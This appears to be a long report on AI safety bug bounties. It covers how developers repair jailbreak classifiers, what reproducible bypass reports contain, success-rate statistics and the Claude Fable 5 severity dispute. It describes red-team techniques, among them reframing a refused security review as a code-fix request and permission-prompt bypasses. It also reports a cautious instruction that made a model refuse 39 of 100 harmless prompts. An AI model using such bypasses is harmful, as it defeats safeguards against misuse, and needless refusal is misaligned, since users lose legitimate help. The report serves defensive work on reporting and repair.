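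### How developers repair a safeguard

A repair may stop only the prompt in the report, or it may remove the mechanism that made the prompt work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows how much this difference matters. Suppose there are N equally likely attacks, testers try them at random, and each repair stops only the attack just found. Finding and stopping them all takes N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) attempts on average. For 100 attacks that is about 519, because towards the end nearly every attempt repeats an attack that the developer has already stopped. If the 100 attacks instead exploit ten equally common mechanisms, and each repair removes a whole mechanism, the same formula with N = 10 gives about 29.3 attempts. If repairs work only half the time, that doubles to about 58.6. Real attackers don't choose at random, so these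 numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a developer should try variants of a reported prompt before treating the problem as fixed.

Retraining a classifier is the repair with the best published figures. Sangfor now uses AI agents to generate and check the training examples, and retraining its classifier for a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of which are human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The new system closed 14 of 15 threats in two months, but it failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff had to take over. These are the company's own figures for a small classifier that reads one exchange at a time, and the times don't include the release review.

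Fast retraining helps only if someone notices the problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to stop some familiar types of jailbreak in two update steps, with little loss on ordinary prompts. When Ming and colleagues tested the same method on two new kinds of misinformation, it did not adapt, because the texts looked ordinary and its detector never flagged them.

Careless retraining can make a classifier block more harmless requests, but this is avoidable. Before one update, Sangfor's classifier wrongly blocked 17.8% of the harmless requests in a test about gambling. Retraining on only the examples that the old version had classified wrongly or with low confidence reduced this to 8.8%. Adding some easier examples reduced it to 1.5%, and the classifier also caught more of the harmful requests. Sangfor's training data included harmless requests on the same subject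 as the harmful ones, so that the classifier couldn't simply learn to block every mention of gambling.

Some weaknesses need a *redesign*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that the government testers found, but one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report what a redesign of this kind costs. They work at Anthropic and compared four versions of its classifiers:

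| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, with a costlier second check for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version, which also uses the model's internal activity | 3.5% | 0.050% |

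The first redesign made the safeguard stronger but increased the computing it needed by half, and Anthropic needed two more versions to reduce it. *Exstill* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its newer classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the original ones in 2025.

Refusals have fallen by less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but their own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%. On ten million queries, the new rate would produce 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at the 2025 rate and 7,300 at their own figure for the previous generation. These figures count every refused query, including any that deserved refusal, and the average may hide that some users are refused more often than others. When used alone, the check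 on the model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate by running the classifier on a month of real traffic in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a system makes decisions but doesn't act on them. Other developers could do the same to see what a repair would block before it affects any users.

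*Further refusal training* changes the main model, which Ming and colleagues note is expensive to update, so it is probably a poor choice for an urgent repair. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a simpler change, a standing instruction telling the model to be more careful. The instruction blocked nothing harmful, and the model refused 39 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with eight when it had no added safeguard. This was one instruction in one experiment, and refusal training may do better, but the result shows why developers should measure refusals of harmless prompts even for a change that looks cautious.

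*Product fixes and access limits* can be much faster. OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacked AI agent, so the quick repair is weak evidence about how fast a developer could fix a jailbreak. Turning off a feature or restricting it to approved users can also take effect quickly, but it takes the feature away from people who never misused it.

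*Account action* removes the attacker without repairing the weakness. According to OpenAI, by the end of AISI's testing, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered many moderation alerts and probably lost their account. AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off bans for them. Account action is a useful stopgap, but a banned attacker may open another account or pass the method to someone else. A mistaken ban also hurts an innocent user much more than one refused answer does.

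### Telling finders what is already known

If a known flaw can't be fixed before launch, the developer can warn finders about it. Anthropic's security bounty has carried such a notice since at least 7 May 2026. The notice concerns Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks the user for permission before running certain commands. Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass this step. It still welcomed reports of bypasses, but warned that it would probably close as duplicates any that the fix would also cover.

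This is fair to finders, who can decide to spend their time elsewhere. But it uses "duplicate" broadly, because a finder could discover a method that nobody had reported before and still receive nothing. Anthropic can defend this because its rules allow only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. However, a finder can't check whether the cause is the same, and the notice gives no date for the repair. A better notice would include a target date and state that any method that still works after the repair will be treated as new.

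A public notice that a biological classifier is weak in a particular area would help attackers find the gap. Anthropic gave government testers a list of documented vulnerabilities to guide their search. A developer could give accepted participants a similar list and tell the public only that some reports may cover problems already being repaired.

### Sorting four invented weaknesses

Suppose the publisher of detective novels, which now gets its classifier from an outside supplier, reviews its chatbot before opening a bounty and finds four weaknesses.

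| Weakness | What the review found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A wording from a fan forum gets the chatbot to name the murderer | Works in 14 of 20 attempts for each of ten novels; the supplier can retrain the classifier in a week | Fix first |
| The classifier misses many answers in Welsh | Two retraining attempts failed; the supplier promises a new version in three months | Publish as known |
| The chatbot gives away the endings of famous old novels | Works every time, but any encyclopaedia gives the same endings | Exclude from scope |
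| The classifier sometimes stops working for everyone | Nobody knows why, and the supplier has not agreed to investigate | Postpone launch |

The forum wording comes first because it is public, works widely and is quick to fix. If it were not fixed before the programme opened, the publisher would probably receive the same report many times.

The Welsh problem is also real, but the publisher knows about it and has scheduled a fix. It can tell finders that it will treat reports about Welsh answers as duplicates for three months. If the chatbot gave advice on chemistry, a public notice would be unwise. The developer should tell only accepted testers, and perhaps stop the model from answering high-risk questions in Welsh until the new version arrives.

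The famous endings are out of scope because revealing them does no harm. A developer should not exclude harmful weaknesses because they are hard to fix. It should also be ready to reconsider whether a weakness is harmless. CAISI's testers first thought that the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an agent hijack and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

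The last weakness justifies a delay because it could make every other result meaningless. If a finder gets a murderer's name while the classifier is down, nobody can tell whether the prompt would have worked with the classifier running. The publisher also has no one who can repair the fault, so it should settle this with the supplier before it offers bounties.

### Does waiting delay discovery?

If the product is already public, each week of preparation gives attackers more time to exploit unknown weaknesses, and someone who finds a weakness may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to open public reporting channels as soon as possible, and they have good reason to distrust delays that the developer alone controls.

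A small invited trial avoids much of this problem, because outsiders can look for new weaknesses while the developer repairs the known ones. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggested privately inviting trusted testers as one format for AI safety bounties. Anthropic used this approach in 2024 for a safeguard system it had not yet released, so any weakness the testers found could not harm users in the meantime. The company explained in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* that a first phase by invitation would let it refine its processes and give timely feedback.

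OpenAI's work with AISI shows how quickly a small trial can lead to fixes. From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger.

A trial cannot find everything an open programme would. Anthropic says public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks. An invited group also leaves out ordinary users who find a serious bypass by accident. The developer should therefore delay only the paid, advertised programme and keep an unpaid contact route open from the start.

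The developer also needs a way to decide when the trial is over. One useful sign is how much the testers' findings overlap. If two testers work separately and each finds ten weaknesses, with eight in common, they have probably found most of the easy ones. If they have only one in common, many more are likely to remain. The developer should also check that it is repairing weaknesses at least as fast as testers find them, and set a date for reviewing the decision. In 2024 Anthropic said that it planned to open its programme more broadly, but two years later its biological bounty still takes only accepted applicants. A developer may have good reasons to keep dangerous biological questions within a small group, but it should not call the programme a trial if it plans to restrict access indefinitely.

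## What must a report contain so that someone else can reproduce it?

A report is reproducible if an assessor who follows it under the same conditions gets the harmful answer about as often as the finder did, even if the answer's wording varies. The finder therefore has to record the conditions as carefully as the prompt, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Anthropic's security bounty pays nothing for a report that is too vague to reproduce. When two people report the same fault, it pays only for the first report received, and only if staff can fully reproduce it. Anthropic asks anyone who emails it about a jailbreak for "enough detail for us to replicate the issue", but the finder has to work out how much detail that is.

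### The fields of a complete report

Every report needs a *unique ID* so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The *reporter* field names someone the recipient can ask when a step is unclear. The reporter can use a pseudonym if they answer messages sent to it.

The *time* of each attempt, with the time zone, lets the developer find the conversation in its logs and see which versions of the model and classifier were running. The date the finder sent the report is a poor substitute, because the finder may have run the tests weeks earlier.

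The assessor needs the *product and model version* to know what to test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and, because local laws differ, the finder's location. For example, a finder might use Claude on Anthropic's website, through an API (the interface that other programs use) or inside another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues audited asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A finder who can't see the version should write "unknown", because a wrong guess could lead the assessor to test the wrong system.

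*Settings* include anything the finder could have changed, such as whether the model reasons at length before answering, whether it remembers earlier chats, and the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. An assessor who tests at a lower temperature may see the same refusal every time and conclude that the bypass doesn't work.

*Tools and system instructions* also affect the model's answer. System instructions are text that a company puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A finder who wrote them should include them in the report, and one who can't see them should say so. If the model used a tool, the report should include a copy of what the tool returned, because a web page that hijacked an agent may change before someone else tries to reproduce the attack.

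The *full transcript* should include failed attempts and give every message as text, because an assessor can't copy a prompt exactly from a screenshot. A session ID, which identifies one conversation in the developer's logs, lets the developer compare the transcript with its own record and confirm that nobody edited it. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for something more reliable than a box where finders type this ID, such as an automatically generated link.

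The *number of attempts and successes* lets the assessor decide how many tests to run before giving up. These figures mean little unless the finder also explains what counted as a success.

Under *claimed harm*, the finder describes what the answer would let someone do and what the model should have done instead, so that the recipient can pass the report to a specialist in that harm. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, also has a field for "potential policy violations". The first version left out "potential", and people consulted on the design objected that the wording made finders seem to admit wrongdoing. Some forms also ask for the cause of a flaw. An outsider can rarely know whether training data or a hidden instruction caused it, so the finder should mark any answer as a guess.

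Finally, the report lists *other models affected*. It should distinguish models on which the bypass failed from models the finder never tried, and name any other organisation that already has the report. The finder should also state any plan to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for setting priorities, but only Google and CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, asked for it on their forms.

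### What a tracking ID connects

One weakness can lead to many reports, several repairs and repeated tests, so a safeguard programme needs the ID to link them as well as to follow each report.

If a new report describes a known bypass, the assessor closes it as a duplicate and enters the earlier report's ID. The company then has a second wording to try when it tests the repair. The engineer who retrains the classifier puts the same ID in the record of that change, so anyone who later wants to undo the change can see which bypass doing so might reopen. The company also records each retest under that ID, with the date, versions and count.

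If the finder sends the report to several developers, each will probably give it a new ID. Every copy should keep the original ID, and each developer should record it beside its own. Two developers can then confirm that they are working on the same bypass without sending each other the prompt.

A report's ID identifies the report, not the weakness it describes. In software, a CVE ID names one vulnerability in a public catalogue, however many people reported it. A safeguard programme can similarly create a record for each weakness and link reports to it, but it is hard to decide whether two wordings exploit the same weakness. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI expected many near-identical reports and suggested software that compares their meaning as well as their exact text. Such software can flag possible links, but a repair gives better evidence. If a repair aimed at one wording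 also stops the other, they probably share a cause.

### Tracing tests to a reporter

Two rules in Anthropic's security bounty connect a test to the person who ran it. Finders must create their test accounts with their HackerOne email address, which ends in @wearehackerone.com. They must also add their HackerOne username to each request as a *header*, a line of information sent with the request but separate from its content. Anthropic says this helps it investigate and confirm reports.

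If a finder claims a success at 14:05, staff can search the logs for the finder's username to see what the system received and how it responded. They can also count the attempts, because finders may forget or omit failed ones. The logs also help staff tell an authorised test from a stranger's attack.

A header containing a username is weak proof of identity, since anyone can type someone else's. The account's email address is harder to fake. Neither helps when someone finds a bypass by accident while using an ordinary account, so a safeguard programme that copied these rules should also accept a session ID or an exact time.

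### How many attempts are enough?

If a prompt works in seven of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 70%. Its true rate, the share of successes over a very long run of attempts, could be quite different. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of attempts. Let n be the number of attempts, p the share that succeeded and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The two ends of the interval are:

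(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For seven successes in ten, p is 0.7 and n is 10. The part before the ± sign comes to 0.892, the part after it to 0.343, and the divisor to 1.384. The lower end is therefore (0.892 − 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40%, and the upper end is about 89%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Establishes a true rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
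| 7 in 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% | No |
| 21 in 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% | Yes, narrowly |
| 70 in 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | Yes |

Uncertainty in a measured success rate matters when a rule sets a threshold, as OpenAI's 50% rule for attacks on agents does. The hijacked browsing agent in the earlier example leaked the address book in 13 of 20 attempts. Its observed rate of 65% passes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the test does not establish that the true rate is above 50%. A programme with a threshold should publish the minimum number of attempts and say whether the observed rate must pass the threshold or the test must establish that the true rate does.

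A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is common but fails when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. For ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose a finder tries one prompt ten times on each of ten questions and succeeds 70 times. If the model answered seven questions every time and refused three every time, the repeats added almost no information. For estimating how the prompt would do on similar questions, the result is seven successes in ten, which has a much wider interval than 70 in 100. The report should therefore give the number of successes for each question as well as the total.

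Picking the best of many prompts also inflates the measured success rate. If 50 prompts each work 30% of the time, a finder who tries each one ten times has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one succeed seven or more times. Reporting only that prompt would make it look far more reliable than it is. To avoid this, the finder can choose a prompt first, then run it again in a fresh batch and report only those results.

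### When the system changes between tests

A report should give the time of each attempt, because a developer can retrain a classifier or replace a model without changing the product's name. Suppose a finder succeeds seven times, the developer updates the classifier, and the next three attempts fail. The overall success rate is seven in ten, which may not describe either version. With the times, the developer can use its release log to separate the results by version.

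An update after the report arrives can cause other mistakes. An assessor who tries the prompt a week later and gets only refusals may close a valid report, even though the bypass worked when the finder tested it. When the finder retests after a repair, they may credit the repair for a refusal that came from a new model released the same day. If the developer later goes back to the old model, the bypass may return.

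If the developer keeps the earlier version available, assessors can check whether a repair worked by running the prompt on that version with and without the repair. If the prompt succeeds less often with the repair, and nothing else has changed, the repair is very likely the reason. Both runs need enough attempts to rule out chance. A true success rate of 50% before and after the repair would be consistent with a drop from 7 in 10 to 3 in 10, but not with a drop from 70 in 100 to 30 in 100.

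A finder outside the company usually can't choose which version of the model to test, but can run a *control*, which is a harmless prompt that the model answers only some of the time and that the repair shouldn't affect. If the control's success rate also changes a lot, something other than the repair has probably changed.

### Saved conversations, scripts and packaged evaluations

A report should include the conversation as a saved file. Copying prompts out of a report by hand is slow, and a lost line break can change the result. A link to the chat may stop working if the finder closes the account or the developer bans it.

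When a bypass works only on some attempts, it helps to include a script, a short program that sends the prompt many times. The script should start a new conversation each time and record the time, the settings, the model name that the API returns and the complete answer. The finder must remove any passwords or access keys before sharing it. Scripts usually work through the API, where the classifiers may differ from those in a consumer app, so the finder also needs to test an app bypass in the app itself.

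A *packaged evaluation* adds the questions, the rule for marking the answers and the result the finder obtained. An assessor can run it and compare their result with the finder's without guessing what the finder counted as success. The organisers of a 2024 exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON required finders to submit reports in this form. Preparing the package takes the finder more work, but the developer can add it to its regression set and rerun it after every change.

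If a second AI model marks the answers, an update to that model can change the success rate even when the target has stayed the same. The package should therefore include some answers marked by a person, so the recipient can check whether the automatic marks still agree with them. Some security researchers also asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to upload a working demonstration, which would help when a bypass depends on a web page or a chain of tools.

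### Handling reports that contain dangerous material

A good report on a biological bypass may contain a method for defeating the safeguard, a set of dangerous questions and the model's answers. Different people need different parts, so the parts should not all be in one file.

The model's answers are usually the easiest part of a report to leave out, since an assessor with the prompt can produce new ones. But a specialist may need to see one original answer to judge whether the model gave real help. The finder can put that answer in an encrypted file that only named reviewers can open, with a log of who opened it. The ordinary report includes a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone changes the file. A hash conceals a long document well, but someone could discover a one-word answer by hashing likely words until one matched.

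The finder can also leave out the questions by submitting a script with a blank for each one, which the developer fills from its own confidential list. After the specialist has marked the answers, the developer can delete them and keep only the marks. The developer will need the prompt for as long as it runs regression tests, and should restrict access to the prompt throughout.

Other affected developers also need the prompt, but it doesn't have to go in a public incident database. The FLARE-AI paper describes access controls that give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no central store, and finders can create and download a report without sending it to anyone.

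Child sexual abuse material needs a separate procedure, because possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime, even when a model generated it. A finder should not save a copy or repeat the test. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues audited, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this. The first step of the FLARE-AI form includes a question about such material, and answering "yes" stops the normal submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Child-safety experts also suggested allowing a separate report that identifies the affected model but contains none of the material.

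### A shared template and a tool for filling it in

If every developer designs its own form, a finder has to describe the same bypass repeatedly. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025), whose 34 authors include people affiliated with HackerOne, Google and Microsoft, presents a standard form. Each report covers the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient set priorities. For harmful outputs, the report should also include how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. Some fields fill in automatically, and others are optional.

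Longpre and Appel also want an interface that lets finders stay anonymous while discussing with the developer how to reproduce and fix the flaw. They note that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't support this.

FLARE-AI, which followed in June 2026, turns the idea into a working form. Longpre and colleagues first audited 12 existing systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms differed greatly in how much they asked for, as this selection shows:

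| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A longer form may save the recipient time, but it also discourages finders. The team consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025, and those who report flaws wanted fewer questions, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. The experts came from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, and included nine people from AI developers and 14 academic researchers. The security researchers among them used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. Their feedback led to small but useful changes, such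 as the "unknown" option and a description box for each uploaded file.

The finished form has eight steps. Besides the question about child sexual abuse material, the first step has two yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which later questions appear. A new jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone would normally lead to the questions for vulnerabilities.

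The FLARE-AI form requires an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the flaw's likely impact and the time. Contact details, steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics are optional, so someone can submit a valid report that nobody else can reproduce. This is reasonable for a general form, because an ordinary user who sees something alarming should still be able to report it. A bounty that uses the form should make the steps and statistics compulsory.

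FLARE-AI saves each report as JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read, or as JSON-LD, which adds links between related records. Software can then convert the report into the format that CERT/CC or an incident database uses, which saves copying but doesn't check the content. For example, the FLARE-AI paper's sample report, about extracting part of a model's internal data, names only GPT-3.5-Turbo in its system field. The specific results in its description come from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage, so an assessor who relied on the system field would test the wrong model.

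### How far the routing works

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain that a finder sending a FLARE-AI report chooses recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, with the likely ones already selected. This would save a lot of work, as they estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

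The launch version did much less. On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the finder had to download and send.

One destination for FLARE-AI reports is VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team will review each report sent there and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE ID, which would give every company a common name for the flaw.

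It is less clear that this will help with jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues list CERT/CC's scope as vulnerabilities, and their examples of flaws suited to a CVE ID are prompt injection, model extraction and poisoned training data. So a jailbreak report may reach CERT/CC and go no further. No published figures yet show how many reports FLARE-AI has delivered or how many repairs followed, and the paper leaves FLARE-AI's effect on reporting and triage for future research.

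A government scheme could eventually provide a common format and a shared record. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a US bill that would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to set up a voluntary reporting programme and support a national database of AI flaws. Until such a scheme exists, finders should keep their own list of who received each report and when.

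### A completed report

Suppose the publisher of detective novels has opened its bounty, and a reader finds a new way to make the chatbot name the murderer. Her report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report ID | DN-104 |
| Reporter | "Marginalia", reachable through the bounty platform; test account reader-22 |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:00 to 11:40 UTC; the attached log gives the time of each attempt |
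| Product and version | Chatbot on the publisher's website; model shown as Reader 3; classifier version unknown |
| Settings | Default settings, English, memory off, new chat for each attempt |
| Tools and system instructions | Catalogue search switched on, results attached; system instructions not visible |
| Transcript | All 100 conversations attached as text, including the failures |
| Attempts and successes | One message tried ten times on each of ten novels; 70 successes, with six to eight for every novel |
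| What counts as success | The answer contains the murderer's full name |
| Claimed harm | Spoils the book; the chatbot should have declined to answer |
| Other models affected | No successes in 20 attempts on a rival publisher's chatbot; no others tried |
| Other recipients and publication | Nobody else has the report; no plans to publish |

The publisher searches its logs for reader-22 and finds all 100 conversations. The supplier of its classifier confirms that it made no changes that morning, so the results all come from one version of the classifier. Because the message worked at a similar rate on every novel, the publisher can treat the 100 attempts as one test and estimate that the true success rate is between 60% and 78%.

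An assessor runs the message 30 times on the same version and gets 20 names, close enough to confirm the report. A week later, another reader sends a reworded version of the message, which the publisher records as DN-117. The supplier retrains its classifier on both wordings and enters both IDs in its change record. Neither company has updated anything else.

The publisher then repeats the original test. The chatbot names the murderer in four of 100 attempts, which puts the true rate between about 2% and 10%. DN-117 also succeeds much less often than before, so the publisher links the two reports to one weakness. It adds both messages to its regression set and records the new counts under their IDs. The repair clearly worked, but a patient reader could still get a name by asking repeatedly, and the publisher has to decide whether that is serious enough to need another repair.

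## How should the severity of a bypass be judged?

The severity of a bypass depends on how much harm it makes possible and how likely that harm is. A success rate, such as the four in 100 the publisher measured after its repair, captures only part of this. Developers need severity ratings to decide which reports to handle first, what to pay and whom to warn. They can't set these ratings in advance, because the same answer can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

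### Why severity is hard to fix in advance

When a language model lists the weaknesses in a hospital's software, the list can help the hospital's engineers repair them or help an extortionist break in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes such uses as inherently dual use in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer that sees only the request often can't tell whether an engineer or an extortionist sent it.

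Severity also depends on where the model is deployed. A chatbot can explain how to delete a company's backups, but an AI agent with access to the company's systems could delete them itself. A developer that sells its model to thousands of businesses rarely knows where it will be deployed, and the NCSC and AISI left open how to judge severity in that case.

The severity of a bypass can change over time because other tools change in what they offer. A murderer's name that would spoil a book's launch today may eventually be as harmless as the famous old endings that the detective novel publisher left out of scope. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about cyber security, where a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice.

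A test of what a model can do provides little information about risk by itself. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark covers the first part and some of the second. Similarly, a jailbreak report shows that a harmful answer is possible, but not how many people would use it or what damage they would do. Results also vary with the user's skill, tools and time, so *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends publishing an evaluation's limits along with its score.

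### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe one bypass was, and they had no common scale for settling the disagreement. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, and it calls this a *safety margin*.

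Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs a security company, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

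Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris doesn't mention an exploit, but the two accounts may describe the same output, since attacking a repaired program is one way to test the repair.

According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), the report reached the White House partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes the controls as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. By its account, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak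 and disable access.

Anthropic and the administration were answering different questions. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", as CNAS recounts. A credible source makes it more likely that a bypass works, but does not make it more harmful. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. This reasoning addresses how easily someone could find the technique, but not how much they would gain from it.

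Anthropic then tested how much an attacker would gain. It says that three less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It names eight of those models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to the Mythos class and involved only routine defensive work.

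Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong".

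The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Even if the 99% figure is right, the classifier may not have made the public much safer. It blocks one technique, and the figure doesn't measure how well it blocks variants. It also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore takes very little away from an attacker unless Anthropic's tests are wrong, in which case the original bypass was more serious than Anthropic says.

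### What outsiders made of it

Moussouris argued in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find a bug, repair it and test the repair. She called it "the model working as intended" in an interview with *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes. In July, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier had confirmed her warning, because ordinary debugging requests now went to a weaker model. Her claim that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed was too strong, since Anthropic showed that a developer can block the reported technique, but she was right about at least the direction of the effect on defenders.

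Moussouris's assessment deserves weight because she had read the paper and says Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her hadn't read the paper, so their signatures are weak evidence about what Amazon found, though they are good evidence about what security professionals already do with AI. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the bypass minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

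There is also a reasonable argument that the bypass was serious. Kahn points out that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in someone else's code. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's test were already known or deliberately planted, and the fact that weaker models also found them doesn't show what the technique could have found in harder code. To settle this, an assessor could run the technique on programs with serious flaws that Opus 4.8 and its rivals consistently miss. If Fable 5 found those flaws, the bypass would be serious even if the first results looked routine. Anthropic's published account doesn't describe such a test.

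### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor marks each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
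| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It adds nothing | It gives expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
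| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

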